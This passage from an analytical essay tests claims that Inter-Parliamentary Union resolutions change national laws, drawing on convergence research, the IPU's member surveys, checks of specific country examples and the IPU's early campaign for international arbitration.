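The adoption resolution is a good example. One of its co-rapporteurs came from Belgium, which had already changed its law to give victims better access to justice, and he urged other countries to do the same. Mauritius spoke in favour of action when its own bill was nearly ready. If Mauritius passes the bill in 2027, the IPU could list the law as a success because it follows the resolution and covers the same ground, but the bill was on its way before the delegates voted. Zimbabwe's case is less clear. Its cabinet approved ratification two months after an IPU committee discussed the draft resolution in Tashkent, so there is a small chance that the discussion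 contributed, though the Zimbabwean delegate did not say so.

A hypothetical example shows how badly selection can mislead. Suppose 100 parliaments receive a resolution, and 20 of them already have a bill in preparation. Of those 20, 18 table the resolution, compared with only 32 of the other 80. Over the next three years, all 20 bills pass and no other parliament legislates.

| | Tabled the resolution | Did not table it |
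| --- | --- | --- |
| Parliaments with a bill already in preparation | 18 of 18 legislate | 2 of 2 legislate |
| Parliaments with no bill | 0 of 32 legislate | 0 of 48 legislate |
| All parliaments | 18 of 50 (36 per cent) | 2 of 50 (4 per cent) |

Tabling the resolution made no difference to whether any parliament passed a law, although someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it made a law nine times as likely. To find this out, researchers would need to record which parliaments have a bill in preparation before the vote, and then follow the ones that don't.

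Selection weakens the evidence for an effect but doesn't show that there was none. A resolution might rescue a bill that a government was about to drop, or bring it forward by a year. These effects would occur in exactly the parliaments that the comparison excludes, so a study would need to measure how fast bills moved as well as whether they passed.

Supporters also ask for patience, since a debate can come years before a law, and women's suffrage took decades to spread. A survey taken two years after a resolution would miss an effect that slow. But over ten or twenty years a country also has elections, scandals and neighbours to copy, any of which could explain a new law. A claim of slow influence therefore needs documentary evidence, such as a committee hearing that cites the resolution and a later bill that draws on the hearing.

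## The case that recommendations work only when attached to something stronger

A third view is that the sceptics are right to doubt resolutions issued on their own, but that a recommendation can still change law if it comes with something that makes legislation easier to pass or harder to avoid. Four things might do that: a text ready to enact, a treaty under negotiation, money or expert help, and repeated public comparison of countries.

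Several things could strengthen the recommendation in the earlier example, to regulate the funding of orphanages. A model law supplies the detail that the recommendation lacks. If governments are negotiating a treaty on the subject, the recommendation can influence what the treaty requires, and countries that ratify it then have a legal duty to act. Money can pay for inspectors, and an outside lawyer can adapt a foreign text to the local criminal code. A yearly table naming the countries with no such law puts their ministers in the awkward position of having to explain why.

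Defenders of this view need to show that a recommendation and its support together achieve more than the support alone. If a model law would have spread just as well without an assembly's endorsement, the endorsement added nothing. Showing this combined effect is harder than showing that supported recommendations do better than unsupported ones.

### When states prefer soft law

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) sets out the best-known explanation of why states settle for texts that bind nobody, which comes from the lawyer Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. Agreements differ in how far they bind, how precise they are, and whether they let a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply them. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. A binding treaty is therefore soft if it is so vague that its parties can do as they like,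 and a typical IPU resolution is soft in all three respects.

States tend to choose hard law when they have a lot to gain from cooperating and a lot to lose if others cheat, because legal penalties and damage to reputation make promises more credible. But binding agreements take longer to negotiate, are harder to revise, and intrude more on sovereignty. States tend to choose soft law when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home looks difficult, the subject is politically charged, or the gains would be uneven.

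This complicates any comparison between the two, because if states keep soft law for difficult subjects, it will have a worse record than hard law even if it is the better tool for those subjects. The theory also fits the IPU imperfectly, because it concerns states that can choose between hard and soft law. Legislators at an IPU Assembly cannot conclude a treaty, so we cannot infer from their non-binding resolutions whether soft law suits the subject.

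Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, ask how states move from one level of cooperation to another. They describe three routes:

1. States sign a framework treaty with general duties and make the duties more precise later.
2. A small group makes an agreement, and other states join over time.
3. States start with a non-binding text that later leads to binding commitments.

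An assembly of legislators can start the third route on its own and lobby for the other two, but governments have to take the later steps on all three.

Shaffer and Pollack object that such sequences depend on powerful states wanting roughly the same thing. When these states disagree about who should bear the costs, they may use soft law to undermine existing hard law, or the reverse. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. Soft law loses some of its advantages in such disputes, because states that expect a text to be used against them elsewhere bargain over it instead of exchanging information. This is a problem for the conditional view, because linking a recommendation to a treaty gives it more force but also gives delegations a reason to fight over its wording.

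### Five reasons why laws become more alike

*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) distinguishes five causes of convergence. An assembly that issues recommendations can directly use only one of them.

| Cause | Why a government changes its law | Can a recommending assembly use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imposition | A more powerful state or institution forces it to, often by attaching conditions to a loan | Only if a lender adopts the recommendation as a condition |
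| Harmonisation | International law obliges it to | Only by persuading governments to negotiate or ratify a treaty |
| Regulatory competition | It fears that its rules put domestic firms at a disadvantage | Hardly, since the assembly controls no market |
| Communication | It learns from other countries, copies them or wants their approval | Yes |
| Independent response | It faces the same problem as other countries | No, and this can look like influence when there was none |

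Holzinger and Knill compare the last cause to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment because it starts to rain. They expect it to produce only loose similarity, since some people will put on a hat instead. Close similarity in the details of several laws is therefore harder to explain as coincidence, unless the countries were already very alike.

Communication covers several processes. A government may study a foreign law and decide that it would work at home, or copy a popular law without much study. Experts from several countries may develop a solution together. An assembly best fits the process that Holzinger and Knill call international policy promotion, in which an international institution recommends a model, sets non-binding goals, arranges for countries to review one another, or publishes league tables. Governments that depart from the model or rank low then face pressure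 to justify themselves.

They expect promotion to raise standards, because organisations generally recommend the most progressive national approach. Their examples of promoters include the European Union, the World Bank and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All three have large expert staffs, and the World Bank also lends money. The IPU is less free to recommend the most progressive approach, since very different parliaments have to vote for its texts, and its list of parliaments that failed to report does not rank national laws.

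The theory also qualifies the case for ready-made statutes. Governments are more likely to adopt a foreign model when it fits their institutions and takes little effort to apply, and a broadly defined model fits more easily than a detailed one. A complete draft law should therefore work best among countries with similar legal traditions. It may attract fewer adopters worldwide than a general principle would, but the resulting laws should be more alike. Holzinger and Knill expect these effects but do not test them.

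Harmonisation has limits as well. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, note that states often comply only partially with international regimes. They study the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires its parties to make bribing foreign officials a crime. They test whether enforcement led firms from countries outside the convention to pay more bribes, exploiting the constraints on their competitors. If so, much of the harm can remain even when the parties have similar laws.

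### A test on forty environmental policies

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) tested several of these causes in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, using data on 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. The sample contained the United States, Mexico, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, five countries in central and eastern Europe, and fourteen of the fifteen countries then in the European Union. National experts completed a questionnaire about 40 policies, from limits on lead in petrol to forest protection, and the researchers checked the answers against existing databases.

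They measured similarity by comparing all 276 pairs of countries at the start of each decade. For each policy, they asked whether both countries had it. For 28 of the policies, they also asked whether both used the same instrument, such as a tax or an emission limit. For 21, they compared the exact settings, such as how much carbon monoxide a car may emit per kilometre. Each of these 89 items was worth up to one point, and they converted the total to a percentage. Two countries that both lacked a policy counted as dissimilar on it, so the score rises when countries pass new laws as well as when they make existing laws more alike.

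The average pair was 4 per cent similar in 1970 and 56 per cent similar in 2000. In 2000, similarity was 65 per cent on whether a policy existed but only 33 per cent on its exact settings.

The researchers then used regressions to estimate what predicted the rise in each pair's similarity over each decade, which gave 828 observations. They represented the causes as follows:

- For harmonisation, they recorded whether both countries belonged to the European Union, and scored their accession to 34 other international institutions by how strongly each could bind its members.
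- For communication, they scored shared membership of 35 institutions, including the European Union, by how much contact each provided and how long the countries had belonged.
- For competition, they used trade between the two countries and an index of economic openness.

They also controlled for domestic factors including income, culture, environmental problems and support for green parties.

The table below gives the estimates from the models with all these controls, in percentage points of extra convergence per decade. To make comparison easier, every row except European Union membership shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, calculated from the standard deviations that Holzinger and colleagues report. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

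| | All items | Policies with a binding international standard | Policies without one | Whether a policy exists | Exact settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both in the European Union | 3.0 | 7.7* | −1.9 | 3.3* | 4.1* |
| Accession to other institutions | 4.0* | 4.4* | 4.0* | 3.8* | 3.9* |
| Communication | 3.6* | 4.1 | 1.8 | 6.4* | −2.1 |
| Trade | 1.1 | 3.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

Competition had no clear effect overall, and the openness index did no better than trade. Holzinger and colleagues think governments may have agreed on common rules partly to prevent a race to the bottom, which would hide competition's influence. They conclude that communication mattered as much as harmonisation. The first column supports this, with 3.6 points for communication and 4.0 for accession to institutions. But in a simpler model without trade or domestic factors, the same calculation gives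 about 1.7 and 5.0, so the near-equality depends on the controls.

Joining institutions that can bind their members predicted convergence almost equally well whether or not a binding standard existed for the policy. Legal obligation cannot explain the effect for policies that had no binding standard. Perhaps joining also increases contact, or perhaps countries that were already becoming alike joined the same institutions. Either way, the study separates the effect of law from the effect of talk less cleanly than its labels suggest. The results for European Union membership are closer to what one would expect, with a large effect for binding policies and no detectable effect for the others.

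The regressions also had no measure of imposition. Between 1990 and 2000, Romania went from having 4 of the 40 policies to having 26, and Slovakia from 9 to 27. Both wanted to join the European Union, which requires candidates to adopt its laws. This requirement may have caused some of the convergence that the regressions attribute to communication.

### Contact between governments and contact between legislators

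The study supports optimists with systematic evidence, which the IPU's own reports lack, that contact between countries goes along with more similar domestic laws. For example, a quarter of the 24 countries limited heavy metals in industrial waste water in 1970, and 23 did by 2000, although no binding international standard existed. Hungary copied Germany's standards. Holzinger and colleagues cite case studies that attribute much of this spread to learning and the exchange of information, especially during discussions of a common European water policy. Much of the contact, though not legally binding itself, therefore took place around an institution that could make binding law.

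The contact in the 2008 study was also between governments. The officials who attend meetings of an international environmental body may be the same people who draft the regulations at home, whereas an IPU delegate usually has to persuade those officials or their minister. Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis studied legislators and found no robust link between their opportunities to meet and civil rights at home. The 2008 study therefore makes it more plausible that an assembly could spread laws, but it does not show that one has.

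For an assembly that only recommends, the most relevant column is the one for policies without a binding standard, where the estimated effect of communication is 1.8 points and is not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 4.5, so communication without a binding standard may have no effect, or an effect as large as the 3.6 points found for all items. The estimate for policies with a binding standard is higher, as the conditional view predicts, but it is also imprecise. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

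The difference between having a policy and choosing its settings is much clearer. Communication was associated with countries regulating the same things, but its estimated effect on exact limits was slightly negative. Holzinger and colleagues infer that countries mostly learn general ideas from one another. If the same is true of legislators, a successful recommendation would lead to many laws on one subject with different definitions and thresholds, and checking for shared wording would miss much of its influence. A forum that needed every country to adopt the same threshold would have to attach its recommendation to something stronger.

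All of these results concern laws as written, not how well they are enforced. Holzinger and colleagues warn that countries have an incentive to adopt strict standards for their reputation and then enforce them weakly.

### What would refute the conditional view

One kind of evidence against this view would be many parliaments passing a law after an assembly recommended it in a resolution, without offering a draft, a treaty, help or a ranking. If those parliaments had no bill in preparation at the time, and their records showed that the resolution led to their bills, the recommendation would have worked by itself. One clear case would disprove the claim that recommendations work "only" with support, but it would take several to show that support makes little difference.

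It would also count against the view if recommendations failed even with stronger measures attached. An assembly might offer a good model law, send lawyers to help adapt it and publish each country's progress, yet those countries might legislate no more often than similar countries that received nothing. One such failure could result from a badly written text or a change of government, but repeated failures over about ten years, on several subjects, would cast serious doubt on the view.

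Defenders of this view could explain away almost any result if they defined support after seeing it. Most successful resolutions have a campaign group or a UN agency involved in some way, and most failed model laws could have had more money. Researchers would need to decide what counts as support before finding out which laws passed.

The selection problem that weakens the optimists' case applies here too, because international bodies are more likely to draft model laws, and donors to pay for them, where governments already want to act. Any study of the model laws of southern Africa's parliamentary forum or the Council of Europe's treaties, including its recent one on AI, needs to account for this. Ideally, researchers would compare two groups of similar countries that received the same draft law and the same help, where an assembly had recommended the draft to only one group. If both groups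 enacted it equally often, the credit would belong to the support rather than the recommendation.

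## What parliaments say they did after IPU resolutions

The IPU relies on reports from its members rather than controlled comparisons of this kind. Each year it sends a questionnaire to about a fifth of the member parliaments, and twice a year delegates describe their follow-up in person at an Assembly. These accounts show what parliaments are willing to credit to the IPU, but not whether it deserves the credit. For some of the laws the IPU lists, the dates and legal background largely settle that question.

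### Who answers, and what the IPU asks

The current survey began in 2018. Until then the IPU asked every member to report every year, and only 30 to 40 per cent did, according to its first report on the new system. Parliaments now report on a four-year rota, in alphabetical order within each regional bloc, and any other parliament can volunteer.

Response rates since then have mostly been respectable. They were 67 per cent in 2018 and 69 per cent (31 of 45 parliaments) in the cycle that the IPU described in January 2020. The rate fell to 46 per cent in 2022, then recovered to 71 per cent in 2023, 81 per cent in 2024 and 76 per cent in 2025. According to the IPU, three of the 13 parliaments that did not reply in 2023 (Guinea-Bissau, Ecuador and Haiti) were dissolved or not functioning at the time, so a missing reply does not always mean neglect.

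The next survey results were due in October 2026. In Istanbul that April, the IPU was still encouraging members to supply concrete examples for it. Its page for the October Assembly in Arusha shows no survey report, so the series currently ends in 2025.

Most questions can be answered yes, no or don't know, with space for examples. The most relevant question here asks whether parliament followed up the IPU's work with a law, a decision or some other "specific action". A parliament would answer yes whether it had rewritten its criminal code or sent a letter to the foreign ministry. The examples should distinguish such cases, but the IPU complained in both 2023 and 2024 that some parliaments gave no details.

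The share answering yes was 28 per cent in 2021, 37 in 2022, 40 in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 45 in 2025. The IPU's *Ejercicio de presentación de informes anuales de los Miembros* (2025), the Spanish version of the latest report, describes this as an upward trend.

### What 45 per cent amounts to

In 2025, 29 of the 38 scheduled parliaments replied, and Bahrain and Qatar replied voluntarily. Forty-five per cent of these 31 respondents is 14 parliaments. The table shows the same calculation for the previous two years. Its last row counts every scheduled parliament that did not reply as having taken no action.

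| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled parliaments | 45 | 37 | 38 |
| Scheduled parliaments that replied | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Volunteers | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Share of respondents answering yes | 40% | 38% | 45% |
| Number of parliaments this implies | 16 | 14 or 15 | 14 |
| Share if silent parliaments did nothing | 30% | 31–33% | 35% |

The number of parliaments reporting action did not rise between 2023 and 2025. The percentage rose because fewer parliaments took part. This doesn't make the percentage wrong, since a smaller group should produce fewer yeses, but the trend on the IPU's chart rests on few responses. Each parliament accounted for about three percentage points in 2025, so if two of the 14 that reported action had answered no, the result would have been 39 per cent, about the same as the year before. If the 31 respondents were a random sample of the IPU's members,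 which they are not, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 29 to 62 per cent.

The 35 per cent figure counts parliaments that did not reply as inactive, so the true share is probably higher. If all nine had acted, it would be about 58 per cent. Non-response does not explain the rise very well. Parliaments that ignore a questionnaire are presumably less active than those that fill it in, so the recovery in response rates after 2022 should have lowered the share.

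A bigger problem is that the respondents change from year to year. The Twelve Plus Group, a mostly European bloc, supplied 16 of the 38 respondents in 2024 but 9 of the 31 in 2025. Comparing 2021 with 2025 is fairer, because largely the same quarter of the membership was due to reply in both years if the IPU kept to its four-year cycle. Their figure rose from 28 to 45 per cent, which is the best evidence of improvement in the series. But the IPU restructured the questionnaire in between, and if about 30 parliaments replied each time, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

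The same reasoning gives the opposite result for the parliaments due in 2018 and again in 2022, where the share fell from 54 to 37 per cent. I would not read much into that change either, because the questions differed. The 2018 figure covered decisions that the IPU's work had influenced "directly or indirectly" over two years. The IPU's chart labelled them "new legislation", but the accompanying text called them parliamentary decisions.

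One survey, described in January 2020, did separate laws from other actions. In it, 31 per cent of respondents credited new legislation directly to the IPU's work, and 75 per cent reported concrete action of some kind after IPU meetings. The 31 per cent figure does not belong in the series that starts in 2021, because it comes from a narrower question, but it gives some idea of how many reported actions are laws. If laws made up the same proportion of reported actions in 2025, about six of the 14 parliaments passed one. This is a very rough estimate, and even the narrower question covered laws credited to the IPU's programmes as well as its resolutions.

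All of these figures are self-reported, and it is easy for a parliament to answer yes. IPU texts cover climate, gender equality, peace, human rights, development and technology, and almost any working parliament passes something on one of those subjects every year. Surprisingly, more than half of the respondents in 2025 did not answer yes. Perhaps they were being honest, or perhaps the official filling in the form did not know. The survey does not measure what these parliaments would have done without the IPU, so even completely honest answers could not show that its resolutions changed any laws.

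The survey is more useful on whether parliaments circulate IPU texts, which is their basic duty. In 2023, 85 per cent of respondents had passed on the outcomes of the previous year's Assemblies. The share was 76 per cent in 2024 and 81 per cent in 2025, which is high but shows no trend. Practice varies a good deal between parliaments. The Maldives translates resolutions into Dhivehi and sends them to the relevant committees and ministries, while Uzbekistan's Senate adopted a road map for finding overlap between IPU decisions and the country's legislative plans.

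Debates are less common. The IPU's text says 41 per cent of parliaments held a debate on their participation in the IPU in 2025, but the chart beside it says 45 per cent. The chart is probably right, because 14 of 31 parliaments is 45 per cent and no whole number of 31 parliaments rounds to 41. The previous year's report gives 41 per cent in an almost identical sentence, so someone may have forgotten to update it. Alternatively, the text may have left out the volunteers, since 12 of the 29 scheduled parliaments is also 41 per cent. The discrepancy is small, but it matters because the rise from 2023 to 2025 that the IPU treats as progress is also small.

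### Four national examples

The IPU also publishes examples of what parliaments did, which are easier to check than percentages. Four of them show that claims of the same kind can turn out very differently when checked.

**Australia.** The IPU's 2024 report lists Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which can investigate ministers, legislators and officials. Australia's parliament said it had established the commission in response to the UN's development goal on strong institutions and in line with the values of the IPU's Luanda Declaration. Parliament passed the National Anti-Corruption Commission Act in November 2022, and the commission opened on 1 July 2023. The IPU did not adopt the declaration until October 2023, so the declaration cannot have led to the Act or the commission's opening.

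The commission has an obvious domestic explanation. The government that took office in May 2022 had promised a federal commission during the election campaign, and every Australian state already had an anti-corruption body. A law can be "in line with" a text written after it, and the IPU did not strictly claim more than that in the entry. But the IPU printed the entry directly after stating that its resolutions and decisions had influenced action in parliaments. An IPU director cited the commission again as an example of good practice at the Tashkent Assembly in April 2025, according to the IPU's summary record (2025).

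**Liechtenstein.** The same report lists a cyber security law that Liechtenstein's parliament passed in May 2023. The IPU had adopted a resolution on cybercrime at its Manama Assembly that March. This time the law came after the resolution, but two months is very little time to draft, consult on and pass a bill. The entry does not name an IPU text that the law was supposed to follow.

The wording points to a different source, the European Union's 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems, which the Liechtenstein law implements. The IPU says that the law protects critical services in energy, transport, banking, finance, health care, and drinking water supply and distribution, which match sectors in the directive. Liechtenstein is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most of the EU's single-market law. Holzinger and Knill call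 this harmonisation. EU countries had to pass equivalent laws by 2018, five years before the Manama resolution, so the comparison between parliaments also counts against the IPU's influence. A researcher who looked only at the Liechtenstein law's date would have counted it as a success for the IPU.

**Madagascar.** The Manama resolution encouraged parliaments to ratify existing treaties on the criminal use of information technology, and the IPU reports that Madagascar joined the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection in 2024. This claim is harder to dismiss because the timing fits and joining the convention is the kind of step the resolution encouraged.

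Shared wording cannot show that the resolution influenced Madagascar, because the African Union adopted its convention in 2014, nine years before the resolution, and any matching phrase in Malagasy law probably comes from the convention. Madagascar may also have joined when it did because the convention entered into force in June 2023, after a fifteenth country had ratified it, and countries have more reason to join a treaty that is in force. A committee report or minister's speech from Madagascar that mentions Manama would help the IPU's case, but the entry cites neither. It would also help to know whether African countries whose delegates attended the Manama Assembly joined sooner afterwards than those whose delegates stayed away. If the resolution did contribute, it did so by promoting a binding treaty that already existed, which would support the conditional view more than the optimistic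 one.

**Somalia.** The lower house of Somalia's parliament approved a bill to protect internally displaced people, and the 2025 report credits the IPU with influencing it. The bill bans discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, gender, disability and displacement, and guarantees displaced people access to social protection, livelihoods and financial services. The IPU says the bill was a direct response to its work on humanitarian protection, which is the strongest causal claim it makes in the four cases.

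That claim is hard to test because the entry gives no date and names no resolution, so readers cannot tell even whether the bill came after the resolution. Bans on discrimination are also too common to show where the drafters got them. Somalia had other reasons to legislate. Millions of Somalis are displaced, and the country had already joined the African Union's Kampala Convention on internally displaced people, which requires its parties to write their obligations into domestic law. IPU debates may have encouraged some of the bill's supporters, but nothing in the entry shows it. The entry also reports approval by only one chamber, which does not make the bill law.

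So the first two laws have better explanations than the IPU, and the other two claims remain unproven. The IPU chose these examples to illustrate its influence, so they are unlikely to be weaker than the ones it left out. Some older entries have the same timing problem as Liechtenstein's. The IPU adopted a resolution on migration in October 2018, and its list of follow-up includes an immigration act that Djibouti adopted in January 2019. The list also includes a Latvian law on the diaspora from November 2018, in an entry that begins with the same resolution.

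The reports contain much better evidence for smaller actions. After the October 2017 resolution on the Rohingya, the president of Andorra's IPU group wrote to the head of government asking for financial help for the refugees. The government then contributed to the UN refugee agency, and the IPU calls this a direct result. In keeping with the IPU's advocacy, the president of Uruguay's legislature asked the foreign minister to include a female senator in the government's delegation to a March 2024 UN meeting on women, and the minister agreed. Neither case involved a law, but in both the reports show who made the request and who acted on it.

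These examples suggest that delegates can use IPU texts to persuade their governments to take modest steps. Whether they can get legislation the same way is much less certain, because a bill has many more authors and possible causes than a donation.

### What happens at the accountability sessions

The Tashkent Assembly in April 2025 was the sixth in a row to hold a special session on what parliaments had done about IPU decisions. Tulia Ackson, then the IPU's President, opened it by warning that without accountability those decisions risked becoming "symbolic gestures".

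Much of the session then went to policies that were not follow-up to IPU resolutions. The IPU had invited speakers to present winners of an award it runs with the World Future Council, which promotes policies for future generations. A British legislator described a Welsh law of 2015. Another speaker presented a Philippine programme, launched in 2010, that helps former fighters become farmers. A New Zealand legislator spoke about the Moriori people's covenant of non-violence, which dates from the fifteenth century.

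Some national statements were no closer to the subject. India's delegate talked about the country's biometric identity system, and Morocco's mentioned a papal visit in 2019. Luxembourg reported a clearer connection. Its parliament decided to sponsor political prisoners after a November 2024 visit by a delegation from the IPU's Committee on the Human Rights of Parliamentarians, which takes up the cases of persecuted legislators.

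The session in Geneva that October was similar. The IPU's account (2025) describes eight of the twenty national contributions in detail. Australia's delegation mentioned the beehives on its parliament's grounds, and Germany's presented a 2003 scheme under which its legislators support colleagues at risk abroad. Turkey reported a cyber security law passed that March. Only Azerbaijan's example, on climate oversight, mentions IPU recommendations, and none of the eight names a particular resolution. The April 2026 session in Istanbul focused on youth, human rights and climate. Ghana's delegate reported a new affirmative action law and the abolition of the death penalty, but the IPU's account does not connect either reform to an IPU text.

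The format makes this almost inevitable. Speakers pick their own achievements, and nobody reads out the resolution and asks which paragraphs their parliament has carried out. A delegate with nothing relevant to report can talk about something else, which must reduce the peer pressure that optimists expect these sessions to create. The sessions may still be useful for swapping ideas. The IPU could easily make them more demanding by asking each speaker to name one resolution, one measure that resulted from it and the date work on that measure began.

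### A committee reviews one resolution

Committee reviews come closer to this, because each covers one resolution. In Tashkent, the Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights reviewed the IPU's October 2023 resolution on orphanage trafficking. Traffickers separate children from their families and place them in orphanages to attract donations and volunteers. Linda Reynolds, the Australian senator who had been the resolution's rapporteur, told the committee that up to 90 per cent of children in orphanages have living parents or other family who could care for them.

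In the discussion eighteen months after the vote, no delegate identified a new law that resulted from the resolution. Turkey's delegate came closest, saying that a cross-party commission to investigate violence against children was set up after the resolution was adopted. The commission was still writing its final report. Delegates from South Africa and Indonesia described laws on child welfare and trafficking but did not attribute them to the IPU. Japan's delegate described the growth of foster care, and Uruguay's made a new proposal for an international system of data-based alerts.

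Reynolds said that work was under way to amend Australia's Criminal Code to prohibit orphanage trafficking. If the amendment passes, it will be weak evidence that the resolution changed Australian law, even though it will follow the resolution, cover the same subject and have a documented link to it through Reynolds. She had begun campaigning on the issue in Australia about eight years before the review, long before the IPU took it up, and Australia had passed modern slavery legislation in the meantime. As with Nigeria's campaign to lower the age for candidates, the idea seems to have spread from a national campaign to the IPU at least as much as the other way.

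Kenya and Britain would make better tests. Reynolds told the committee that both parliaments were working on orphanage trafficking legislation. Researchers could find out when that work began, who started it, and whether the sponsors used the resolution or the guide for lawmakers that the IPU made available after the vote. The IPU also offered a webinar, a podcast and a collection of good legislative practice, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe published its own guidance. A new law in either country could result more from these materials than from the vote in Luanda.

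No IPU rule requires the committee to revisit the question when those bills pass or fail. The IPU's strategy for 2027 to 2031 promises expanded indicators for monitoring and evaluating its performance (IPU 2026), which might eventually help. Until then, much of the follow-up depends on individuals such as Reynolds, who was about to retire from parliament.

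## Arbitration, women's representation and climate: the IPU's record on three issues

The IPU surveys parliaments about the last year or two, and supporters can fairly say that a resolution needs longer to change the law. Three issues allow a longer view. The IPU began in 1889 as a campaign for international arbitration, it has worked for more women in parliament since the 1970s, and it now holds events for legislators at UN climate conferences. Historians have studied the arbitration campaign, and researchers have used statistics to explain how laws on the other two issues spread.

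### A campaign for arbitration

In international arbitration, governments put a dispute to an impartial third party and agree to accept the decision. The IPU (2021) says its first name was the Inter-Parliamentary Conference for International Arbitration. Both founders had already tried to promote arbitration at home. Cremer led 234 British MPs in asking US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration agreement between the two countries. Kissling says the request failed even though both houses of Congress supported it. Passy persuaded the French parliament to adopt a motion, but the session ended before anyone could carry it out.

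Most of the legislators at the conference they organised in Paris in June 1889 were French or British. The IPU's *Historical focus* lists 55 French and 28 British legislators, along with 11 from seven other countries.

Governments were using arbitration long before this. Tedoldi (2014), in *Understanding Globalization*, describes rapid growth in its use between 1851 and 1875, and networks of legal experts later helped draft treaties. Other campaigners wanted a permanent court too. British and American delegates, many of them jurists, proposed one in 1893 at the Universal Peace Congress in Chicago, a gathering of peace societies. Delegates from continental Europe opposed it because they feared that a court with sanctions would undermine national sovereignty. The next year's congress, in Antwerp, set up a committee to work on the idea.

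The IPU produced a usable draft plan for the court, though it was not the first to think of one. Philip Stanhope, a British MP and later the IPU's president, took up the proposal at its 1894 conference in The Hague. In 1895 the Brussels conference approved a 15-article plan for a central office and a board of arbitrators chosen by states. The plan relied on the goodwill of governments and included no sanctions.

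Baron Descamps, the Belgian senator who had presided in Brussels, then sent the plan to governments in a "Memorial to the Powers". In August 1896 Stanhope, who had argued abroad for a court, asked the Foreign Office's under-secretary in the House of Commons whether Britain had received the memorial and whether MPs could have a copy (Hansard, the official record of debates). His question doesn't show that ministers used the plan, but the IPU's recent reports rarely document this well how a proposal got from the IPU to a member's own parliament.

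### What governments took from the IPU's draft

The breakthrough came from Russia, which had no legislators in the IPU. Tsar Nicholas II called an international conference, at first to discuss armaments, and Russia later added arbitration to the agenda. Kissling says one of the Tsar's diplomats had attended an IPU conference some years earlier and influenced the decision. But Kissling's source is a 1927 account by Christian Lange, then the IPU's secretary general, so I would want independent evidence before relying on it.

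Twenty-six governments met at The Hague in May 1899, and three of them proposed different courts:

- Britain wanted a list of arbitrators nominated by governments, with a council of diplomats to run the institution.
- Russia wanted a bureau of five great powers, which would appoint a judge for each case.
- The United States wanted the supreme courts of the participating countries to choose the judges. Secretary of State John Hay had told the delegation to propose a tribunal modelled on the US Supreme Court, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*.

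The conference created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was closest to the British plan. It had a list of arbitrators named by the governments that signed the convention, and a bureau in The Hague. Governments could choose whether to use it.

The IPU describes itself as "instrumental" in setting up the court. Kissling largely agrees, saying that the IPU's draft "undoubtedly" influenced the governments' proposals and that Descamps served as rapporteur of the committee that dealt with them. Tedoldi is more cautious, saying that the court was due "at least in part" to IPU members and that the committee's text "perhaps" reflected the IPU's debates.

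Both designs have arbitrators chosen by states, a central office and no compulsion. But neither historian cites shared phrases, and one would expect roughly this design from governments that wanted a court without giving up sovereignty. Tedoldi lists seven precedents that the committee recognised as the court's founding acts, including an 1890 agreement among American states and the Universal Postal Convention of 1891, but not the IPU's draft. The omission is only mild evidence against the draft's influence, since diplomats would prefer to cite treaties that governments had already made.

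The IPU probably helped to shape the court, mainly through Descamps. It is much harder to say whether the court would have existed without the IPU, because the Tsar called the conference, the United States had its own model, and the peace societies were also campaigning for a court.

### Compulsory arbitration and the war of 1914

At its 1904 conference in St Louis, the IPU, led by the US congressman Richard Bartholdt, appealed to President Theodore Roosevelt for a second Hague conference. Its secretary general, Albert Gobat, delivered the appeal. Kissling credits it with helping to bring about the 1907 conference.

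The IPU prepared for the second Hague Peace Conference, in 1907, with another model treaty, this time to make arbitration compulsory. Most governments at the conference accepted an amended version, but the rules required unanimity, so it failed. A plan for a permanent court with its own judges also failed, because governments could not agree on how to appoint them. The German delegation had already opposed compulsory arbitration in 1899 as a restriction on national sovereignty.

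The two drafts make a useful comparison because the IPU produced them only eleven years apart and both reached governments that were negotiating a treaty. Governments created something similar to the procedure proposed in 1895, which they would have been free to ignore, but did not adopt the 1906 draft, which would have taken a choice away from them. Good drafting and access to negotiators may have been necessary for the IPU's success, but they weren't enough when a draft required governments to make a real sacrifice.

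In July and August 1914 the great powers went to war even though the Permanent Court of Arbitration was available. Gobat had written in 1895 that the IPU existed to reduce the role of diplomacy and increase the influence of parliaments on international affairs. Legislators had been reaching agreement at conferences for twenty-five years when the war began, but Tedoldi notes that the governments of the most important European countries, except Italy, did not ask their parliaments to rule on declaring war.

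UN Today's *Bridging nations through dialogue* says the war also forced the IPU into "hibernation". The war ended plans for a third Hague conference, for which the peace campaigner Anna Eckstein had collected some six million signatures, according to Villanova University. The First World War shows that dozens of countries can accept the same institution and still ignore it in a crisis, although it would be unreasonable to blame the IPU for failing to prevent the war.

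The IPU succeeded again in 1920, when, according to Kissling, negotiators used an IPU draft as the basis for the statute of the League of Nations' Permanent Court of International Justice. Tedoldi adds that Descamps chaired the ten jurists who prepared the draft statute. This again fits the view that recommendations work when they feed into a treaty negotiation, especially if their author takes part in it.

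Arbitration is the IPU's best case, but it provides little evidence about changes to national statutes. Governments joined a treaty and named some arbitrators. They did not have to rewrite their criminal codes or regulate an industry, so they converged mostly in their international commitments.

### More women in parliament

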